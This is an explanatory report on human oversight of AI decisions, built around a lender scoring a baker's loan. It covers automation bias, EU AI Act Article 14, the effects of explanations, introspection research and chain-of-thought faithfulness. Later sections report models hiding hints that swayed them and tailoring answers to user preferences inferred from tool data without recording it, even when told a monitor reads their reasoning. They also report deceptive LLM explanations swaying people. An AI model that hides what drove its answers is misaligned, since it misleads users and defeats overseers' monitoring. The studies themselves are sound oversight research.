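The inventory result is the more encouraging one for the baker. A missing shipment is like the roadworks, because a person can spot it when the model has not accounted for it. The Chinese lender's officers, who seem to have raised profits, can also learn such facts because they interview each applicant. An officer who sees only the score and the file that produced it is more like a radiologist looking at the same X-ray as the AI.

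### Other ways to combine people and AI

One reply to the oversight argument is that it applies only when a person looks at an AI's answer and decides whether to accept it. The officer could instead record an estimate before seeing the score, and a formula could combine the two. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) write in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that synergy is well documented when researchers combine independent judgements statistically.

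In the radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher risk estimate than a randomly chosen healthy one, so guessing scores 0.5. The AI alone scored 0.85, and the best statistical combination of its estimates and the radiologists' scored 0.88. But radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw the AI's predictions, even though they could then combine those predictions with their own judgment.

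This answers the claim that people have nothing to contribute, but it doesn't restore the human check, because the officer's judgment is now just another input and the officer no longer reviews the result. If a data error gave the baker an absurd score, the formula would still use it.

The work can also be divided between AI and people. Agarwal and colleagues calculated who should read each X-ray if cases could be assigned based on the AI's prediction. The best choice was usually the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and seldom a radiologist who had seen the prediction. The AI would handle the cases where it was confident, and radiologists would handle the doubtful ones. In the 2026 meta-analysis, dividing the task was also associated with more synergy, but Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments that did this may differ from the others in other ways. Their 2024 review found only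 three experiments that assigned parts of a task in advance, too few to settle whether doing so helps.

Feedback might also help poor checkers improve. Berger and colleagues re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 meta-analysis and found that only 10 had told participants the correct answer after each case. Synergy averaged 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without, but the uncertainty range for the difference includes zero, and no study had assigned feedback at random. Still, the typical experiment gave people about 30 cases in one session with no practice or feedback, which is a poor test of what an experienced officer could learn. Those conditions do resemble lending, though, because feedback there is slow.

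### Rare errors and responsibility

An average can also fail to show whether a human check catches rare, disastrous errors, which may be the reason for having the check. Suppose a model makes such an error once in 10,000 recommendations. An experiment in which 300 people judge 30 cases each covers 9,000 decisions and would probably include at most one such error, so its average would mostly reflect ordinary mistakes.

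Suppose that over 10,000 applications, officers' needless overrides cost a lender $75,000, and the model once approves a group of forged applications that would cost $500,000. The review pays for itself if officers have more than a 15% chance of stopping the fraud, even though it makes the average decision worse.

This is a good reason to keep checks even if g is negative. But it depends on whether officers would catch the fraud, and a checker who has seen thousands of good recommendations may not be looking for a bad one. Even when the stakes are high, giving a person AI advice may not be the best arrangement. In the radiology calculations for one condition, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed diagnosis costs less than $100. If the cost is high enough, radiologists should take part in about half of the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction.

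A lender may want an officer involved for reasons other than accuracy. The baker can explain the roadworks to an officer, and the lender can hold the officer accountable for ignoring the explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, in which case it makes sense to ask whether AI helps people rather than whether people help AI.

Responsibility doesn't necessarily make someone a better checker, though. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, but misconduct hardly changed. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised lenient bail decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, and thinks the recommendation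 may change the consequences a judge faces for a decision. A judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice can share the blame if the release goes wrong. An officer who will have to answer for each override has a similar reason to agree with the score, whatever the file shows.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, including those that assess the creditworthiness of individuals. It would cover a model that scores the baker personally, but may not cover one that scores only a company.

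According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
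- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the trade association Leaseurope, but the EU has postponed them. The amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, sets new start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as credit scoring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A private lender's model already in use by 2 December 2027 is exempt until someone significantly changes its design.

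Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, so a small loss of average accuracy wouldn't defeat its purpose. The second item on its list, awareness of automation bias, is the weak point, because an officer can understand the bias and still be unable to tell which of today's scores is wrong. The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, although a regulator could argue that oversight that catches almost none isn't effective. A lender could prepare for that argument by recording every override and what the borrower later repaid.

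## What explanations do to people's decisions

Loan officers might catch more of a model's errors if they could see the reasons for each score. Researchers in *explainable AI*, a field that tries to make AI outputs understandable to people, have developed several kinds of explanation. Any of these could accompany the baker's 14%:

- *Feature weights* show how much each fact moved the estimate. If the average applicant has a 6% risk, the screen might show +7 points for late payments, +3 for a short trading history and −2 for steady card sales, which brings the total to 14%.
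- *Similar cases* are past borrowers with records like the baker's, shown with whether they repaid.
- A *rule* gives conditions that are enough for the prediction, such as two late payments and less than three years in business.
- A *written rationale* is a short argument for refusing the loan, these days usually from a language model.
- *Stated confidence* gives no reasons, only how sure the model is. For a risk estimate it might be a range, such as 6% to 25%.

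An explanation can influence an officer whether or not it accurately describes how the model reached its estimate. It is meant to help the officer judge each case. An officer who sees that late payments added 7 points can remember the roadworks and override the score. If a florist's score is based on falling sales instead, the officer sees no reason to object and follows it. If this works, explanations will lead people to reject more wrong recommendations and still follow the right ones.

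### Early tests

In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested AI explanations on law school admission questions and on book and beer reviews. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong, according to the summary in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026).

Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) found 393 articles for *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, but only nine had comparable data. In eleven comparisons of AI predictions with and without explanations, the explanations improved accuracy by an average of 0.07 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.15 to 0.30, so the true average could be a modest benefit or a slight harm.

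People given AI predictions with explanations did 0.59 standard deviations better than people with no AI. Most of that benefit probably comes from the predictions rather than the explanations.

Those explanations were mostly highlighted words, feature weights and rules. Language models can write explanations that read more like a colleague's advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict whether someone's income was above a threshold or whether a pupil passed a course. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw a rationale that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

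Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. People who saw a neutral rationale followed the AI more often than people who saw only the prediction, and much of the increase seems to have come from cases where the AI was wrong. The extreme rationales slowed people down and increased reliance less, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Participants learned the right answer after every case, so a lack of feedback can't explain these results.

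In an experiment on misinformation with 589 people, *Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) found that deceptive explanations persuaded people more than honest ones did.

Honest arguments can have a large influence too. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help them analyse data. At each of four steps, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. All of them heard the agent's case, so the experiment can't separate the effect of its arguments from the effect of knowing what it favoured.

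### Screening ideas at MIT Solve

The best evidence from real work comes from MIT Solve, which runs contests for projects with a social purpose. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) studied 72 experts and 156 volunteers from the wider community as they decided which of 48 health projects should advance to the next round. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of three conditions: no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4 without a rationale, or one with a written rationale.

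Screeners were 9 percentage points more likely to fail a project when they had AI recommendations, with or without a rationale. The rationales made no significant difference on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts. On subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement, screeners followed recommendations 12 percentage points more often when they came with a rationale. The experts were as susceptible as the other screeners.

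One plausible reason is that screeners can check a factual claim against the application, but have no similar way to check a claim that an idea lacks promise. Mouse-tracking data give this some support. When the AI judged that a project failed an objective criterion, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to override that judgment, especially if they had been given a rationale for it.

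A later version of the paper, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), compared the screeners' decisions with in-depth evaluations by experts. Screeners with AI made better decisions than those without it, but adding rationales to the recommendations did not improve decisions further.

The 2026 version is less favourable to rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) reports that in this version, bare recommendations improved decisions and recommendations with rationales did not. Screeners with rationales were especially likely to follow advice to reject, so they turned down more projects that the expert panel would have advanced. The versions differ on whether screeners with rationales did better than screeners working alone, but in both, rationales raised compliance without making decisions any better than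 a bare recommendation did.

The experts' opinion is an imperfect standard, since a project they liked might still have failed, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But this kind of error should worry a lender. If the lender added rationales to its model's scores, its officers might agree with the model more often and defaults might stay level, which would look like success. The extra mistakes would be refusals of good borrowers, which lenders rarely discover.

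### More accuracy without better judgement

However, in the 2026 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, experiments that gave people explanations tended to find larger gains. Explanations weren't randomly assigned across experiments, so the experiments that included them may have used better AI or more suitable tasks.

Even if explanations caused the gains, they may have done so only by making people follow the AI more often. Suppose officers and the model disagree about 100 loans, and the model is right about 75 of them. A rationale makes the officers accept 10% more of the recommendations, right and wrong alike. They gain 7.5 correct decisions and lose 2.5, for a net gain of 5. If the model were right about only 40 of the loans, the officers would gain 4 correct decisions and lose 6, even though they would be just as bad at spotting errors as before.

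In an experiment by Mishra and colleagues, 240 people judged the prices of used cars with help from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations improved people's accuracy by making them follow the AI more, but did not make them better at catching its mistakes.

Some participants also saw what the AI had concluded from the photographs and from the technical specifications. They followed its advice more when the two assessments agreed, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement was unrelated to whether the AI was right. Seeing the assessments conflict didn't change participants' decisions.

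Someone who accepts the performance argument might welcome this, since a stubborn officer who is persuaded by a rationale will usually make a better decision. But the lender could get the same effect by telling officers to trust the model more. Persuading officers doesn't help a baker whose score is wrong, so it doesn't answer the oversight argument.

Understanding a model can also make people follow it less. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* describes a field experiment at a large fashion company, where employees decided how many products to send to each shop. When they felt very uncertain, they accepted more recommendations from a model they couldn't interpret than from an interpretable one that performed about as well, and they made better decisions with the model they couldn't interpret. People who can see how a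 model works may find more reasons to overrule it, some of them mistaken.

### The cost of checking

These results make more sense if people have limited time. Checking an explanation against the file, like checking the bank statements in the earlier example, is worthwhile only if the benefit justifies the time it takes.

A wrong score still costs $3,000, and the officer's time still costs $30 an hour. If the model errs in 0.5% of cases, the expected loss is $15 per application. The table compares three ways of checking.

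| Check | Cost | Share of errors caught | Expected saving | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the score with bank statements (20 minutes) | $10.00 | 50% | $7.50 | −$2.50 |
| Study a list of 200 feature weights (15 minutes) | $7.50 | 10% | $1.50 | −$6.00 |
| Look up the one fact that mattered most (1 minute) | $0.50 | 20% | $3.00 | $2.50 |

A sensible officer would do only the last of these. A complete explanation would be even harder to use than the list of 200. The Chinese lender's system draws on more than 20,000 variables, so an officer who spent one second on each variable's weight would need over five and a half hours per applicant. A usable explanation must therefore leave out almost everything, possibly including the part people would have questioned.

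A short, fluent rationale can also make checking seem less worthwhile than it is. Suppose the model errs in 1% of cases, so that comparing the score with the bank statements saves $15 on average. The check costs $10, so the officer should do it. But if the rationale sounds so reasonable that the officer puts the chance of error at 0.5%, the check appears to save only $7.50, and the officer skips it. If the rationales for wrong scores sound just as reasonable, the true chance is still 1%, and skipping the check loses the lender an average of $5 per application.

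People do seem to ration their attention to AI explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict whether university students would drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion (with an explanation in most groups), and then chose again. One explanation contained a hidden instruction to pick the wrong answer, as a test of attention, and 87% of the people who saw that explanation failed the test. In 44.8% of cases, participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation.

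This may be less careless than it looks, because the hidden instruction was in the easiest case, where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice and an explanation could add little. When the AI disagreed with them, people spent almost twice as long on their second choice. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, although they would have reached 73% by always following the AI.

Reading the explanation instead of the evidence is a less excusable way to save effort. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that the explanation drew participants' attention away from the shift plan they were supposed to judge. They liked having explanations, but accepted the AI's advice about as often without them.

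A lender could pay officers to check more, but this gets expensive as the model improves. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, from Knowledge at Wharton, describes research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that organisations may have to spend more to motivate people to oversee a more reliable AI. In the bank statement example, if officers bore the $10 cost of the check themselves and earned a bonus only for each error they caught, the bonus would have to exceed $c/(sp)$. That is $200 at an error rate of 10%, but $4,000 at 0.5%, which is more than the error costs the lender.

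### Answers that are cheap to verify

If the effort of checking is the problem, a better explanation makes checking easier. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with mazes, as Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) reports. An AI suggested which exit was correct, and online workers decided whether to believe it.

Turn-by-turn directions through a maze didn't reduce over-reliance on the AI at any level of difficulty, because following them took as much effort as solving the maze. A picture of the AI's route reduced over-reliance if it showed the route running into a wall, and reduced it further if the line changed colour there. Explanations helped most in the hardest mazes and had no effect in easy ones, where people could find the exit themselves.

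Bonuses for correct solutions also reduced over-reliance, much as payment did in the film experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue that an explanation helps people decide well when it lets them verify the AI's answer. The gain is largest when verifying the answer is much easier than finding it. For example, it takes a while to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051. If an AI suggests 83 and 97, anyone can check with one multiplication. Reading a page about how the AI found them would take longer and give less assurance that they are correct.

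For many tasks in the earlier experiments, an explanation didn't let people check the answer this way. Someone who reads that a pupil's absences counted against him still doesn't know whether he passed. Likewise, nobody can verify today whether the baker will default next year. A loan officer can check only the forecast's inputs, such as whether the payments really were late or whether a monthly income is missing a zero. An explanation could therefore help to catch data errors and missing context such as the roadworks, but it would help much less if the model has the right facts and gives them the wrong weight.

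An AI's stated confidence is quick to read and contains no argument that could sway the reader. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) reports on experiments by Ruth Cohen and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave a fluent explanation and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In the first version of their paper, the researchers called this a "Persuasion Paradox". In August 2026 they replaced it with a more cautious version, in which the differences between four kinds of support narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055).

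A result that close to the threshold is still weak evidence that the kind of support matters. But stating a confidence level helps only if the level is accurate or people have learned to correct for its errors, as the participants in Li and Steyvers's dot experiment did when they got quick feedback.

### People who avoid explanations

Even an informative explanation that takes little effort to use can't help people who don't look at it. In Chan (2026), *Preference for Explainable AI*, participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender. They decided which of two unemployed borrowers would get a real, interest-free loan of $10,000, after an AI had rated one as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

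Some participants earned more if the borrower repaid. They were more eager than others to see the ratings but also more likely to avoid the explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In one condition, they skipped explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay didn't depend on repayment. The gap almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

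Participants who learned that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers were more likely to override its recommendation, which could cost them their bonus. Those who didn't look could follow the AI without having to decide whether to risk the bonus, so they were mainly avoiding that decision rather than the time spent reading.

A second experiment removed the question of fairness. An AI had labelled a loan high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay for an explanation that revealed whether this gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying full-time for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason for the label, they now knew to discount the label. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%.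 It rose by 23.7% only when the researchers guided them through the reasoning.

The baker's loan shows what they missed. As before, the lender earns $1,500 if the baker repays and loses $13,500 if not. Suppose the officer thinks there is a 50% chance that the late payments explain the high score. An officer who knows about the roadworks would put the real risk at 8% if the late payments are the reason and 14% if they aren't. Without an explanation, the average risk is 11%, so the loan would lose $150 on average and the officer refuses it. With an explanation, the officer can approve the loan in the half of cases where it is worth $300, so the explanation is worth $150 on average. An officer who has never heard of the roadworks would refuse either way and gain nothing from the explanation.

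Chan's participants seem to have used their own knowledge in place of the explanation. If officers do the same, those best able to correct the model will be the least interested in its explanations.

### Making people think first

Designers can also use *cognitive forcing*, which interrupts people so that they reason for themselves, for instance by making them answer before they see the AI's advice or wait for it to appear. In a 2021 study that Spillner and colleagues describe, Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that three such designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the designs less.

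In *Thinking Twice*, Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske (2026) gave 130 people the bat-and-ball puzzle and the three-door Monty Hall problem. People without AI got 33% right, and those with ChatGPT available from the start got 49% right. People who were first invited to answer alone, and could then consult ChatGPT and revise, got 67% right.

Their first answers were only 38% correct, so attempting the puzzles alone didn't make them much better at solving them. It seems to have made them more willing to ask for help, since they used twice as many of the available prompts (1.33 per person instead of 0.63). Asking was bound to help here because ChatGPT's answers were always right. If some had been wrong, asking more questions could have led to more errors. The experiment therefore shows that a first attempt can reduce under-reliance, but not whether it helps people reject wrong advice.

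Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested over-reliance directly by having 214 people review an AI's plan for a piece of writing, along with the resulting draft. Some first answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some considered how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and the rest did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without adding mental effort. Doing both exercises was no better, so giving people more to do doesn't necessarily make them think more. Participants believed the what-if questions had helped them more, which suggests that a lender shouldn't choose a design by asking its officers which one they prefer.

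Forcing people to think also takes time. If officers spent five minutes on their own estimate for each of 1,000 applications, the lender would pay about $2,500 for their time. If the model errs in 0.5% of cases and each error costs $3,000, the estimates would have to prevent at least one of the five expected errors to cover that cost. The lender could ask the questions about assumptions only when the officer's estimate and the model's fall on opposite sides of the lender's 10% limit, as 8% and 14% do for the baker.

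## How well people and AI systems explain their own decisions

When the baker asks why the loan was refused, the answer can give a reason that justifies the refusal, or it can name what actually caused it.

Suppose the officer refuses the loan because the baker resembles a borrower who defaulted last year, but writes that the bakery has traded for less than three years. The written reason justifies the refusal if the lender's policy allows refusal for a short trading history. But it didn't cause the refusal, because the officer would have refused this baker even after ten years of trading. An explanation is *faithful* if it reports the cause of the decision. "The baker reminded me of someone" would be faithful, but it wouldn't justify the refusal.

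People who ask for an explanation often want a justification. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, gives the example of a child who, when his mother asks why he ate his brother's dessert, says that his brother stole a sausage from him first. This answers her question even if it wasn't his real reason. But a lender that wants to predict how a loan officer will treat a similar applicant needs to know what caused the officer's decision.

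### Stockings, detergent and two cords

People often misstate the reasons for their decisions without meaning to. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a study in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position. When interviewers asked directly whether position had mattered, almost everyone denied it.

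In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words and later answered questions, such as one asking them to name a detergent. Learning "ocean–moon" made them more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. They explained their answers by saying things like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all the students could still recall them.

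Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment by Maier, who asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. Once they were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. Within 45 seconds, they typically tied a weight to one cord and swung it like a pendulum. Even when pressed to explain how they got the idea, fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Some had first seen a different hint, which Maier knew to be useless, and all of them credited that one.

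Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people can't observe how they reach such decisions. People instead name a cause that seems plausible, and they are right when the real cause happens to be obvious.

These experiments don't show that any particular explanation was false. If 20 students in 100 say "Tide" and 10 would have said it anyway, their mothers' use of Tide may be the real reason for half of the 20. A shopper who says she preferred the last pair because it felt softer might also be right, if handling it last made it feel softer. Her explanation would leave out an earlier cause, but that is a less serious error than inventing one.

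In the study most relevant to AI recommendations, students guessed how people had behaved on average in three experiments, and some first learned how one person had behaved. This information strongly influenced some guesses and had no effect on others, but the students who received it reported relying on it moderately every time. Similarly, a loan officer who claims to have only glanced at an AI's score may not know how much it influenced the decision.

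### Choice blindness

Hall, Johansson and colleagues wrote in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no research programme had continued the work of the earlier paper, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, despite its fame. To remedy that, they had devised an experiment in which a researcher can catch an individual explaining a choice they didn't make.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

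Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, but even after interviews at the end, no more than 26% of swaps were counted as detected. Swaps between less similar faces were no easier to detect.

Independent raters found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion between the reasons people gave for swapped photographs and those they gave for photographs they had chosen. Some reasons for the swapped photographs could only refer to the wrong face. For example, someone who had chosen a blonde woman cited dark hair. Others clearly came from the original choice, as when someone praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the swapped photograph.

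The experiment shows that people can entirely make up a confident, detailed explanation, but not that they usually do so for choices they really made. Johansson and colleagues mention that conclusion only as a "radical reading". Choosing between strangers' faces matters little to most people, and a loan officer might be quicker to notice a swapped file. Still, a lender can't tell from a fluent written justification whether it gives the actual cause of the decision.

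### Choices that people explain well

In more recent experiments, people have described their own decisions more accurately. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues had people make 100 choices between pairs of rental homes, each described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute, and the researchers separately estimated those weights from the choices.

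When people chose between homes, the correlation between the weights they reported giving each attribute and the estimated weights averaged 0.80 in one experiment and 0.86 in a second. For choices between films, it averaged 0.57. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without them were still 0.75 and 0.82. A group of 147 decision scientists had predicted a correlation of 0.44.

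These results could still fit Nisbett and Wilson's theory if people had inferred their weights from their own choices or from common sense. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer for estimating the weights accurately. The observers' correlations were lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that an outsider can't work out, though this knowledge might come from knowing their own habits rather than from observing their thoughts.

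The task made self-knowledge easier because a table listed every attribute and people had instructions to pay attention to how they chose. Nobody would think to list "furthest to the right" as an attribute. A loan officer can probably report fairly well how much late payments count compared with card sales, but may not know whether an applicant's manner affected the decision. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students who watched a teacher behave coldly found his accent irritating and said it had made them like him less. Most of the students who saw the same man behave warmly found his accent attractive.

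### The illusion of understanding other people

The baker has to judge the officer's reasoning from outside and may be overconfident about it. Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner (2022), in *The Human Black-Box*, asked roughly 1,200 people to rate from 1 to 7 how well they understood how a human expert or an algorithm makes a decision. Half first had to explain the process in detail, which tends to expose gaps in what people know.

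| Decision | Human | Algorithm | Human, after explaining | Algorithm, after explaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk that a defendant reoffends | 5.35 | 3.96 | 3.22 | 3.03 |
| Job applicant's video interview | 5.92 | 4.15 | 3.74 | 2.94 |
| Diagnosis from an MRI scan | 4.69 | 3.17 | 2.94 | 2.61 |

When people did not have to explain the decision process, they thought they understood the human much better than the AI system. Having to explain it lowered their ratings of how well they understood both, but lowered the ratings for the human more.

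Bonezzi and colleagues think this happens because people project their own reasoning onto other humans. In one experiment, they told some participants that ordinary people find it easy to judge whether a defendant will reoffend, and others that it is very difficult. After trying to explain a judge's process, the first group lowered their ratings of how well they understood it by 1.38 points. The second group lowered theirs by only 0.48, because they had claimed less understanding to begin with. The same information did not significantly change the illusion of understanding an algorithm. In another experiment, asking people to think about how they differed from a radiologist also reduced their illusion of understanding the radiologist.

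This is good evidence that people overestimate how well they understand experts, but it doesn't measure how hard experts are to understand. Projection can also be accurate. A baker who would forgive late payments during roadworks may correctly expect the officer to do the same. Projection fails when the officer reasons differently, and the baker gets no warning of that.

### Why a model's reasons may not be its causes

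A credit classifier outputs a decision without an explanation, so someone has to construct one, for example by calculating feature weights. A language model can write an explanation of its own decision, but there is no guarantee that it accurately describes how the model reached that decision.

The model produces text in small pieces, calculating each piece from all the text before it. If the officer asks why it recommended refusal, the model runs the same kind of calculation again to answer. It has learned from human writing that includes many reasons for refusing loans, so it can write a sensible one whatever led to this refusal. Nisbett and Wilson's participants did something similar when they named a plausible cause.

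Many current models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is more likely to reflect how the model reached its answer because the model calculates the answer partly from it. But the question can also influence the answer without going through the written steps. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites evidence of "Reasoning Theater", in which models settle on an answer early but keep producing reasoning.

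### Planting a hint

Researchers test the faithfulness of a model's chain of thought by asking the model a question twice, the second time with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should include the hint as a reason.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, cites a 2025 study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young then tested 12 reasoning models with openly available weights on 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. Another AI model judged that the reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not reliably acknowledge the hints more often.

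| Hint | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorised access to the key | 79.4% |

The figures depend heavily on who is judging. A second method, which accepted any matching phrase and sent only unclear cases to AI judges, put acknowledgement of the professor at 97.3%, the highest of the five. Mentioning a professor is easier than admitting that the professor's opinion decided the answer. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% here rather than 39%, perhaps partly because Young's hints were blunter. A language model's answers can also vary between runs, as *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out, so a switch isn't always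 due to the hint.

Someone who sees only the final answer learns much less than someone who also sees the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. If the lender's system hides the chain of thought, the officer may read a tidy rationale that omits something the reasoning stated openly.

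In practice, an influence may also be harder to spot than a planted answer. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, gave 15 open-weight models evidence of a user's preference, such as liberal or conservative politics. The evidence was either in the user's message or in material fetched by a software tool, such as emails. Some of it summarized the preference plainly, and some left the model to infer it.

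The researchers looked at answers that followed the preference and checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. In all 15 models, the reasoning recorded this less often when the evidence came through a tool than in a message, and less often when the preference was only implied. Telling the models that a monitor would read their reasoning didn't reliably remove the difference between messages and tools. An assistant with access to the officer's emails might therefore pick up on the officer's dislike of bakeries and lean towards refusal without recording this in its reasoning.

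### Whether explanations predict behaviour

Hint tests become less useful as models improve, because a model that ignores the hint has nothing to acknowledge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reports a different test of 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. If an explanation reveals how a model decides, it should help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar case.

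The observers were five other AI models. Each saw a model's answer about one case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and predicted its answer about a real patient who differed in one or two respects. They did this with and without the model's explanation. The measure is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

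If observers are right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the explanation eliminates 30% of their errors (0.06/0.20), and this is the gain. The models' actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations written by a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. This resembles the advantage people had over observers in the home-rental experiment. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) reports an even closer parallel. Language models accurately described the weights they gave to different attributes, and became more accurate with training.

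Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five observers predicted wrongly after reading them. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, the model chose to swerve.

An explanation can also predict a model's behavior without being faithful, because it can accurately describe what the model tends to do without describing how the model does it. None of these figures can be used to rank models against people, because the tasks and measures are too different.

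### Tests that work on a model

A lender can check a model's explanation in ways that it can't check a loan officer's. Suppose a model puts a bakery's risk at 14%, above the lender's 10% limit, and the written rationale cites the bakery's short trading history. The lender can change only that entry in the file and run the model again. If the risk falls to 11%, it is still above the limit, so the trading history alone doesn't explain the result. If removing the late payments instead lowers the risk to 7%, the rationale left out the decisive factor.

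When a language model's answers vary, the lender would have to run each version of the application many times. If the model recommends refusal in 80 of 100 runs with the late payments and in 30 of 100 without them, the late payments clearly matter, though some of the 80 refusals would have happened anyway.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) asked ten models for the smallest edit to a text that would reverse their own answer, then checked whether the edit reversed it. Larger models succeeded much more often.

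A loan officer can't reassess the baker's file as if the late payments weren't there, because the officer remembers them. The lender could send altered versions of the file to many officers and learn what sways them on average, but that wouldn't establish what swayed this officer on this file. Changing inputs has limits for models too. Two facts may matter only in combination, so changing one at a time may not show how they affect the decision, and the baker can't run the test at all without access to the model.

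Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) call a written step faithful only if the model's internal activity represents the step's content and that representation helps produce the answer.

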